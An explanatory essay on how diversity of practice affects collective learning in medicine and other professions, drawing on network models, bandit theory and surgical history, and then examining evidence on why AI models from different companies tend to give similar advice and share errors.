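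Doctors who see everybody's results agree faster but are more often wrong, because one unlucky batch of results can persuade the whole group to abandon the better treatment. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the same batch persuades only a few, and the others keep collecting data that may later change those few doctors' minds. With ten doctors, cutting each one's contacts from nine to two raises the chance that the group settles on the better treatment from about 89 to 97 percent.

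Zollman found that stubbornness can also preserve a variety of approaches. Doctors with strong initial beliefs keep using a treatment through a run of bad results, and in that case it helps if everyone shares results. But when doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the group to compare them before settling on one.

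His historical example was the stomach ulcer. Until the 1950s, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall established that *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers, which won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. It was sensible for each researcher to trust Palmer's large and careful study, but it was a problem that nearly all of them did so at once.

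*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) reached a similar result for problems whose parts interact. Suppose a clinic's treatment program scores 60. Changing only the drug lowers the score to 50, and so does changing only the follow-up schedule, but changing both raises it to 80. A clinic that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 60. Lazer and Friedman simulated groups working on problems with many such interactions. Members copied their most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of their own. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but finished lower, because everyone copied the same decent solution before anyone found a better one. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), a simulation study mainly about AI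 tools, found the same pattern when copying was more frequent.

### Whether less communication really helps

Later work gives several reasons to doubt that doctors should read fewer of each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with other settings. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the advantage of sparse networks fell below 2 percentage points once the new treatment was 1 point better than the old, and vanished once it was 2.5 points better. Larger groups also gained little from sparse sharing. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original tiny gap between treatments, groups reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time with full sharing and 100 percent with sparse sharing, but sparse sharing took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing.

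The 10-point gap in the two-treatment example lies far outside the range where sparse networks helped. But real doctors don't treat 1,000 similar patients between one update and the next, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks helped more when batches of data were smaller, because short runs of luck mislead people more often. Many open questions in professional practice involve small differences and small caseloads, and it is hard to say whether sparse networks would help with them. Rosenstock and colleagues were unsure too, and concluded only that their findings should lower confidence that the effect is common in real communities.

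They also pointed out that restricting the flow of data is a strange remedy when good data are scarce. A field can instead demand more evidence before it drops an option, or have some people continue to investigate both. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, where people sometimes try the option they think is worse, sparse networks did better when people rarely experimented, and full sharing did better when they experimented often. Transient diversity was necessary in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed. Doctors can therefore all read the same results and still learn, as long as some of them keep acting differently. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that the mechanisms that sustain diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

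Experiments with people have produced conflicting results about which networks help groups find better solutions. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), had groups of 16 play an online game in which they searched a map for oil and could see where their contacts had drilled and what they found. Theory predicted that sparse networks would do better on this kind of map, but the better-connected groups did better. Mason and Watts traced this to the players' own choices about when to copy and when to explore, which the simulations had fixed in advance. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) found the reverse in a data science competition, where groups with less efficient communication networks discovered better solutions in every trial.

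Some of the conflict comes from how people use their contacts. In simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic (*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, 2016), sparse networks performed better when people copied their most successful contact, and dense networks performed better when people copied whatever was most common among their contacts. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (*Copy or collaborate?*, 2025) distinguished copying a contact's whole solution from collaborating, in which a person keeps her own solution and asks which next steps her contacts, with their different skills, can see from there. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense ones did better when people mostly collaborated.

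Doctors can learn from a colleague by asking what she usually does, which is closer to copying, or what she notices about a particular patient, which is closer to collaboration. On complex problems, the best solution found by groups that mostly copied was worse than the best the same people would have found working alone. But copying raised the group's average performance, which matters more to a patient who sees one ordinary doctor. Akçakır and colleagues found that a little copying was enough to spread a good solution to everybody in the long run.

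The same network of contacts can increase one kind of variety and reduce another. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with 16-person networks, in which tight clusters led people to gather more diverse information but propose less diverse theories. In a review of the field, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief quite complex.

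### When varied clients do the exploring

All of these models leave out differences between clients. A doctor who always does what looks best for each patient may still use several treatments, and the field may learn about all of them without anyone setting out to run an experiment.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out when this is enough. In their basic model, a client with characteristics *x* who gets option *i* has the result

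*x* · β*ᵢ* + random noise

where β*ᵢ* measures how each characteristic affects the result under that option. The decision-maker doesn't know the β's and estimates them from past clients. Suppose treatment A currently looks better for older patients and B for younger ones. Greedy choices then send patients to both, the estimates for both improve, and a mistaken belief about where to draw the age line corrects itself.

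The proof requires a condition that Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi call covariate diversity. However clients are split in two by a weighted score of their characteristics, those on each side must still vary enough, in every characteristic and combination of characteristics, for the decision-maker to estimate all the effects. If this condition holds and there are two options, greedy choice learns about as fast as any method can. With more options, or without the condition, it succeeds only some of the time. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) supports the general idea in a related model, where greedy choice has guarantees close to the best possible whenever the data are diverse enough.

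The two-treatment example does not meet the condition, because the doctors believe the alternative is 5 points worse for every patient, so no patient's characteristics would lead them to choose it. Variety among clients helps only if it changes what the practitioner would do. The theorem also assumes that someone records each result and uses it in the next decision, which a scattered profession often fails to do.

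Bastani and colleagues designed a procedure called Greedy-First for cases where the condition might fail. It begins by making the apparently best choice for each client and tests whether the estimates are improving as fast as they should. It starts exploring deliberately only if they are not. Bastani and colleagues argue that this suits fields such as medicine, where giving someone a treatment that looks inferior may be unethical.

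### Doctors who experiment

Treating depression involves trial and error even with a single patient, because antidepressants work well for some people and poorly for others, and doctors can't reliably predict which. A patient who does not improve on one drug will often try another. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used insurance claims to study these decisions in *Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (2020). Among skilled doctors, those who prescribed a wider range of drugs had patients with better outcomes. But prescribing that violated even loose professional guidelines was associated with worse outcomes.

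In their model, the value of experimenting depends on a doctor's skill. A doctor who judges accurately how a patient is responding learns something from each prescription, so trying a drug with uncertain prospects is worthwhile. A doctor who judges responses badly takes the same risk but learns less, and does better by staying with a few familiar drugs. Two doctors with the same initial beliefs about the drugs can therefore develop quite different habits, both sensible. In simulations, making more drugs available sometimes made results worse.

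This is some of the best evidence that variety within a doctor's practice can be a sign of good judgment, but it is weaker evidence that the profession learns from that variety. Currie and MacLeod observed associations in claims data, and doctors who vary their prescriptions may be better in other ways too. What a psychiatrist learns from one patient's response also tends to help only that patient, and perhaps the psychiatrist's next few patients, unless somebody collects the results for colleagues to use.

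### From radical mastectomy to breast-conserving surgery

The history of breast cancer surgery shows what dissenting practitioners can and cannot do for a field. In 1894 the American surgeon William Halsted reported his results with the radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed that cancer spread outward from the breast in an orderly way, so a wide enough operation could remove all of it. The radical mastectomy remained the standard operation in the United States for about 75 years.

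Some doctors treated breast cancer with less surgery than was standard. In London, Geoffrey Keynes treated women with radium and limited surgery from the 1920s and reported encouraging survival in 1937. George Crile Jr., at the Cleveland Clinic, turned to smaller operations in the 1950s. In Toronto, Vera Peters reported in 1967 that women who had only the tumor removed and then received radiation survived about as well as women who had larger operations.

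Their results failed to convince most surgeons, who had a good reason for doubt. Doctors who offered smaller operations might have chosen women with smaller tumors, who would have lived longer under any treatment. Randomized trials removed that doubt. In 1971 Bernard Fisher, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, began a trial that compared radical mastectomy with removal of the breast alone, with or without radiation, and found no significant difference in survival. In Milan, Umberto Veronesi compared radical mastectomy with removal of a quarter of the breast followed by radiation, and in 1981 he also reported no difference. A second trial by Fisher compared mastectomy with lumpectomy. After 20 years the groups had survived equally well, though cancer had returned in the same breast in 39 percent of women who had lumpectomy alone and 14 percent of those who also had radiation.

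The dissenters did not settle the question, but the trials probably could not have started without them. Fisher needed surgeons willing to leave a woman's chest muscles, and later most of her breast, in place. Decades of smaller operations had shown that the results were at least not disastrous, and had created the divided expert opinion that Freedman would later make a condition of an ethical trial. If every surgeon had followed Halsted, asking volunteers to try a smaller operation would have looked like asking them to be undertreated. Even so, the first results of Fisher's lumpectomy trial came in 1985, 48 years after Keynes's report.

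### Physicians' preferences as a natural experiment

Researchers have since found a way to extract more from ordinary disagreement. Comparing patients who got a drug with patients who didn't is unreliable, because doctors choose the drug for a reason. Comparing patients of doctors who *like* the drug with patients of doctors who don't can be better, if patients end up with one sort of doctor or the other more or less by accident. The effect of the drug is then

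difference in success rates ÷ difference in how often the doctors use it

Suppose that doctors who favor the alternative treatment give it to 80 percent of their patients and other doctors give it to 30 percent. If the alternative succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other treatment 60 percent, the first group of doctors will succeed in 68 percent of cases and the second in 63 percent. Dividing the 5-point difference in success by the 50-point difference in use gives 10 points, the true difference between the treatments. This works even if each doctor carefully chooses which patients get each treatment.

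Alan Brookhart and colleagues introduced the method to drug research in *Evaluating Short-Term Drug Effects Using a Physician-Specific Prescribing Preference as an Instrumental Variable* (2006). They studied whether COX-2 inhibitors, a newer class of painkillers, caused fewer stomach complications than older painkillers, as randomized trials had found. A conventional analysis that adjusted for 17 differences between patients found almost no benefit, probably because doctors gave the newer drugs to patients prone to stomach problems. When Brookhart and colleagues instead used each doctor's previous prescription as a sign of her preference, they estimated 1.3 fewer complications per 100 patients. The estimate was imprecise, but it agreed with the trials that the newer drugs caused fewer complications.

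The method is valid only if doctors' preferences affect patients solely through the choice of treatment, which isn't always true. In Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's study, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, because radiologists differed in skill. A researcher who treated their habits as a natural experiment would wrongly conclude that diagnosing pneumonia causes doctors to overlook it.

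The method also depends on doctors disagreeing. If the two groups of doctors came to use the alternative for 52 and 48 percent of their patients, the expected difference in success rates between the groups would shrink from 5 percentage points to 0.4. Researchers would then need about 150 times as many patients for an equally precise answer. The alternative would be as common overall as before, but almost all the remaining variation in treatment would come from differences between patients, which can mislead researchers comparing the treatments.

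### Variation that teaches nothing

Most variation in practice has never served as an experiment. When Glover compared tonsillectomy rates across English districts in 1938, the districts could in principle have learned from each other immediately. Yet for nearly half a century, their differences taught the profession very little about which children needed the operation. Jack Paradise's randomized trial in Pittsburgh, published in 1984, showed that tonsillectomy reduced throat infections in severely affected children.

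From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, reportedly with great success. The treatment did not spread, partly because other doctors never saw his results. He could not get them published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In Zollman's model, a doctor in his position would have shared his data with at least two colleagues, and the truth would have had a fair chance of spreading. Real practitioners often keep no usable record, and colleagues may dismiss the record of someone who does.

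Even with better records, the two groups of patients may not be comparable. Suppose the alternative treatment is no better than the standard one, but the 50 doctors who use it work in richer towns, where patients recover 10 points more often whichever treatment they receive. The data would show the same 10-point gap at the same 6.7 standard errors, and a bigger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Something like this happened with hormone therapy after menopause. Large observational studies reported less heart disease among women who took hormones, but women who chose hormones had tended to be healthier to begin with. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo, reported slightly more heart disease in the hormone group.

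A field might therefore learn faster if its practitioners varied less. Brent James, who led quality improvement at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system based in Utah, has made the most persuasive case for this. He and Lucy Savitz described the system's methods in *How Intermountain Trimmed Health Care Costs Through Robust Quality Improvement Efforts* (2011). The methods were modeled on a project by Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician who was testing an artificial lung for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Morris needed a consistent comparison group, but he and his colleagues set their ventilators inconsistently. They wrote a detailed protocol for the settings, knowing that parts of it were probably wrong.

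Clinicians could overrule the protocol, and James expected them to whenever a patient needed something else. The team recorded every departure and reviewed the reasons. If clinicians kept departing at the same step, the team treated that as evidence against the step and rewrote it. Departures fell from 59 percent to 6 percent within four months. Survival among the sickest patients rose to 44 percent, when doctors had expected 9.5 percent from earlier experience. In Morris's small randomized trial, published in 1994, the artificial lung did no better than the protocol.

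Survival rose compared with earlier years, but intensive care had also improved in other ways, so the protocol can't explain the whole rise. The reasoning behind the method is still sound. When everyone starts from the same plan, departures are easy to see and come with a written reason. Outcomes also vary less. If standardizing care reduces the standard deviation of hospital stays from six days to four, a study of the next change needs fewer than half as many patients to detect the same effect. A hospital can also choose at random between two versions of a step, as trials embedded in routine care do.

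This is a serious objection to defending varied practice as a way to learn, and it seems decisive for most of the variation in the Dartmouth Atlas. Doctors who differ out of habit, and whose results no one compares, are not exploring in any useful sense. But Intermountain's protocol, like March's code, was improved by drawing on people who deviated from it. The clinicians who overruled more than half its instructions had trained before it existed and had their own views about ventilators. The drop in departures to 6 percent could mean that the protocol had come to include what they knew, or that they had stopped challenging it, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

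A protocol that improves through small departures can also get stuck in the way Lazer and Friedman described. Breast-conserving treatment required two changes together, a smaller operation and the addition of radiation. After lumpectomy alone, cancer returned in the breast far more often than after lumpectomy with radiation, while early trials of adding radiation to a mastectomy had found no gain in survival. A team that began with Halsted's radical mastectomy, tried one modification at a time and kept only what worked could have improved that operation without ever reaching breast-conserving treatment.

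## Why AI models tend to recommend the same things

Alan Morris and his colleagues wrote their ventilator protocol deliberately, and clinicians at Intermountain could see each step, overrule it and record why. When users don't ask for a particular approach, an AI model gives its default answer, which can provide thousands of practitioners with the same starting plan without anyone having chosen it.

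The complaint that AI always gives the same advice can refer to three different patterns, and each needs its own test.

| Pattern | Test |
|---|---|
| One model repeats itself | Put the same case to one model many times |
| Models agree with each other | Put the same case to models from different companies |
| Models ignore context | Change a fact that should alter the answer, and see whether it does |

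These patterns can occur separately. For every sepsis patient, one model might recommend fluids first while a rival product recommends an early vasopressor. Each would repeat itself, but the two would never agree. Two models might also agree on every case and still respond to context, as two good radiologists might. A model that answered at random would ignore context without repeating itself.

### From training text to a default answer

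Developers first train a model to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts it to make the word the author wrote more probable. The result is called a base model. Suppose half of what a profession has written about a condition recommends treatment A, 30 percent recommends B and 20 percent recommends C. A base model that has learned this text well will complete a sentence about the best treatment with A, B and C in roughly those proportions.

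The proportions in a model's training data reflect what people wrote, which can differ from what practitioners did and from what worked. A guideline that hundreds of websites copy counts hundreds of times. John Lykoudis treated ulcers with antibiotics but could not publish his results, so his work would hardly appear in the data. A model trained only on surgical writing from 1960 would have recommended the radical mastectomy for breast cancer.

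A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it further. In preference tuning, people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that are predicted to rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

When someone asks a question, the software picks each word of the answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near 0 makes the software almost always pick the most likely word.

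### How a taste for familiar text narrows the answers

Preference tuning can make a model's answers more uniform even when the raters have no view about which treatment is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to typicality bias, people's tendency to rate familiar text more highly. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* as

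*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*)

where *u* is the answer's real usefulness, *p*₀ is its probability under the base model, and α measures how much raters reward familiarity. Tuning seeks the distribution of answers with the highest average reward, minus β times its distance from the base model. That problem has a known solution:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Substituting the reward into the solution turns the familiarity term into an extra power of *p*₀:

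*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^γ · exp(*u*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If treatments A, B and C are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all three and cancels out. This leaves only the power γ, which is greater than 1 whenever raters favor familiar text. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the tuned model's probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities again.

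| Stage | A | B | C | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| After tuning, γ = 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| Tuned, then sampled at temperature 0.5 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 76% |

Treatment C started with a fifth of the recommendations and ends with about one in 45, although nobody in the process judged it inferior. A practitioner who asks once will almost always see A, usually with good reasons attached. (The last row is exact only for one-word answers, because the software applies temperature word by word.)

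If one answer is much better than the others, as prescribing a beta-blocker was for an ideal candidate after a heart attack, its usefulness, represented by the factor exp(*u*/β), outweighs familiarity. Typicality bias acts mainly as a tiebreaker, so it narrows answers most on questions with several acceptable answers, where variation can be legitimate. It also makes a better but less common option less likely to be recommended. To draw level with A, C would need to be better by enough to make up a ratio of 2.5 without the bias and 6.25 with it. Because the usefulness term is exponential, the bias exactly doubles the advantage in quality that C needs.

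To test whether raters favor familiar text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same question and had the same correctness rating. Raters still gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α, the strength of this preference, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

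However, familiar wording is often clearer, so part of α may reflect real usefulness even among equally correct answers. The test also concerned wording rather than recommendations, and a rater who prefers conventional sentences might be just as happy with a conventional sentence about treatment C. The mechanism narrows professional advice only to the extent that unusual recommendations also sound unusual. That seems likely, but HelpSteer does not measure it.

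Other kinds of tuning don't always narrow a model's answers. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that this could make a model's answers less or more varied than those of the people it was meant to match, depending on the model and the data. Tuning also doesn't delete the rarer answers. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing just by asking the tuned model for several answers with their probabilities.

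### Why models from different companies agree

If each company's model tended to recommend different things, a profession whose members used several products would still see several approaches. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and checked how often the wrong answers were the same. They looked only at wrong answers because two good models will naturally agree on right ones.

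On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or were similar in size or design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection to each other, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

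The same pattern appears among newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their error correlation, meaning how far they tended to be wrong on the same cases, averaged 0.56, where 0 is no relation and 1 is complete overlap. Five smaller open models were right only about 66 percent of the time, but their error correlation was just 0.20. Across all six leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The errors of a leading model and a small one were almost unrelated (0.07).

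Hard questions could produce this pattern without any shared misconception, because every model is more likely to get them wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore adjusted for how many of the small models had missed each question, and the correlation among leading models barely changed on the main dataset.

Two answers from the same model still tend to have more similar errors than answers from different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Switching models therefore made the errors somewhat more independent, though much less than a user might expect.

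Law offers an example closer to professional work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 305 multiple-choice questions, reviewed by legal experts, without searching for sources. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, since each question had only three wrong options. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Opus. A lawyer who checks one leading model against another may therefore get the same mistake from both and take their agreement as confirmation.

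Some of the errors that the most accurate models share may actually be errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will seem to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors because it makes fewer real ones. Manrique and colleagues found that one of their ten hardest questions had a misprinted option and two others relied on a document that the models had not received. Faulty questions could therefore exaggerate how much agreement rises with accuracy, though they would have to be common to explain correlations as large as those Hossain and colleagues found.

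Nobody has established why the errors overlap. Companies train on much of the same public text, use similar designs and tune their models in similar ways to please raters, and some models learn from text that other models wrote. Hossain and colleagues tested one of these explanations by applying a form of preference training to three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Typicality bias may make each model more repetitive, but this result suggests that preference training alone does not make different models err alike. Shared training text is a plausible cause, and it would also explain why better models agree more, since they have learned the same text more thoroughly.

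### Correlated forecasts

Forecasting provides a test with an answer key that no model could have influenced. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability that the event would happen, and Spiro computed its error as

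error = forecast − outcome

with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. The models might have seen some outcomes in their training text, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average became 0.78. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

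Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The number does not support so strong a claim, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two people who know nothing, each choosing a probability at random between 0 and 1, for events of which half happen. The random choice contributes 1/12 to the variance of each person's error, and the outcome contributes 1/4. Only the outcome is common to both people, so their errors correlate at

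(1/4) ÷ (1/12 + 1/4) = 0.75

although their forecasts have nothing to do with each other. The models did better than random guessers, so shared opinions may well account for part of the 0.77, but the figure alone can't show how much. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes those from earlier research and not from the same questions. The judging tests by Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem, because two judges who guess at random between two answers have uncorrelated errors.

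*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) instead correlated the forecasts themselves. Seven models estimated the chances of a win, draw or loss in 104 soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. This figure has the opposite weakness, since it includes justified agreement about which team is stronger. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found tightly correlated predictions among the strongest standard models, but Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more from the rest. This suggests that how a company trains its model can still make a difference.

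Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the site's combined forecast before that month with its forecast from February 2023 onward. The forecasts had moved toward what the models would later predict (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved toward the truth, as forecasts do when news comes in. After accounting for the movement toward the truth, Spiro found a remaining pull toward the models of 0.023, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.36). A pull of that size would mean that a crowd 10 points away from the models moved about a quarter of a point toward them.

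This is weak evidence that nothing spread. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. Few people could have formed a habit of consulting ChatGPT by early 2023.

A third analysis suggests that people may have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, people's errors varied across five topics, including technology and health, in much the same way as the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, for example, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but five topics are very few, and the change could easily be due to chance. Also, if several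 technologies happened to arrive late, people and models would look equally overoptimistic.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers can't measure errors and must compare the answers with each other. The largest such comparison is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, selected 100, and had every model answer each one 50 times. The main results cover 25 models. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored how similar any two lists were. A score of 1 means the lists are identical.

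For 79 percent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, a two-dimensional plot showed the answers falling mainly into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

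Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed these results and collected answers from 15 newer models. They mainly object that unrelated requests make a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, and will look similar for that reason alone. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs scoring above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues had compared scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still some real sameness, but less than the original baseline suggested.

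The river appeared in 90.2 percent of the original answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent, with dozens of other comparisons making up the rest, so the data also don't support treating the river and the weaver as the two main comparisons. In the newer models' answers, the river's share was 80.5 percent. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more careful claims on some of these points, and describes the unrelated requests as a guide to the scale of the scores, not as a matched baseline.

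Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers concentrate, but they argue that no one has shown them to be narrower than people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people asked for a metaphor might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small survey to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that most of the responses had come from AI.

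This objection also applies to professional advice. If 80 percent of a model's answers recommend one treatment, the model narrows practice where doctors are evenly divided but widens it where 95 percent already choose that treatment. Researchers cannot tell which effect the model has by measuring its answers alone.

### Business strategy

The clearest case of models agreeing about professional advice comes from management. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models to choose between opposing strategies on seven questions, such as whether to compete with a distinctive product or a cheaper standard one. Each model answered 50 times. On most questions the models tended to choose the same side, favoring distinctive products over low cost, technology that assists workers over technology that replaces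 them, and long-term over short-term results. The models differed substantially on only one question, whether to explore new markets or exploit an existing business.

Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop" and attribute it to the training text, where fashionable management terms have pleasant associations and words like "commoditization" do not. Competing on low cost can be an excellent strategy, as Walmart and Costco have shown, but people write fewer blog posts about it.

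They then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT to test whether different wording would change the advice. On the questions about distinctive products and assisting workers, no change of wording reduced the favored answer by as much as 2 percent. On the other five questions, the answers moved by 22 percent on average, sometimes toward the favored side and sometimes away from it. Most of that movement came from the order of the options, since reversing it made the favored answer 19 percent less likely.

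Another 15,000 trials varied the amount of detail about the company and the type of company, from technology startups to banks, hospitals and nonprofits. The advice shifted by 11 percent on average, again in both directions. When ChatGPT did not have to choose one strategy, it often recommended pursuing both at once, which strategy scholars have long warned against.

This is good evidence that models repeat themselves and agree with each other, but weaker evidence that they ignore context. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but an adviser who favored long-term results for most companies might be right. Knowing that a company is a bank isn't enough to decide whether it should compete on price. A stronger test would pair companies for which strategists agree the advice should differ, such as a discount grocer whose customers compare every price and a watchmaker whose customers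 pay for the name. The article also gives no figures for how human managers or consultants would answer, and they too might rarely choose "commoditization" from a list.

### Four hospital dilemmas

AI models sometimes disagree about medical decisions, however. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases on which guidelines give limited direction and hospital doctors are known to differ. They gave each case five times to each of six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a product built for medicine. In one case, a man with heart failure had a hemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. Most models recommended the transfusion because he was below the threshold, but others recommended waiting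 because he was stable and the extra fluid could strain his heart.

The models disagreed on every case. Landon and colleagues report each model's majority answer and how often it gave that answer, which is enough to calculate how often two answers matched.

| Decision | Models on each side | Two answers from the same model match | Two answers from different models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse now, or wait | 4 to 2 | 67% | 52% |
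| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, or hold it | 3 to 3 | 67% | 46% |
| Send a patient home despite a worse kidney test, or delay | 3 to 3 | 87% | 42% |
| Give a temporary blood thinner before a procedure, or don't | 1 to 5 | 80% | 70% |

On average, two answers from the same model matched 75 percent of the time, and two answers from different models matched 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Different models agreed more closely only in the last case, where all six cited or alluded to guidelines against the temporary drug.

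The products also differed in how consistent their answers were. OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation all five times in every case, in short, confident terms. Doctors at a hospital where everyone used OpenEvidence would therefore have received the same recommendation for a given case, while doctors at hospitals using a mix of products would have received varied advice. None of the models' answers mentioned that the question was open, so a doctor who asked once would have had no sign that another product, or the same one asked again, might recommend the opposite.

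The study is small, with only four cases and five runs, and the models date from early 2025. Landon and colleagues also chose cases that divide doctors, which makes the models more likely to disagree. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the worry, that every model gives every doctor the same answer to every open question.

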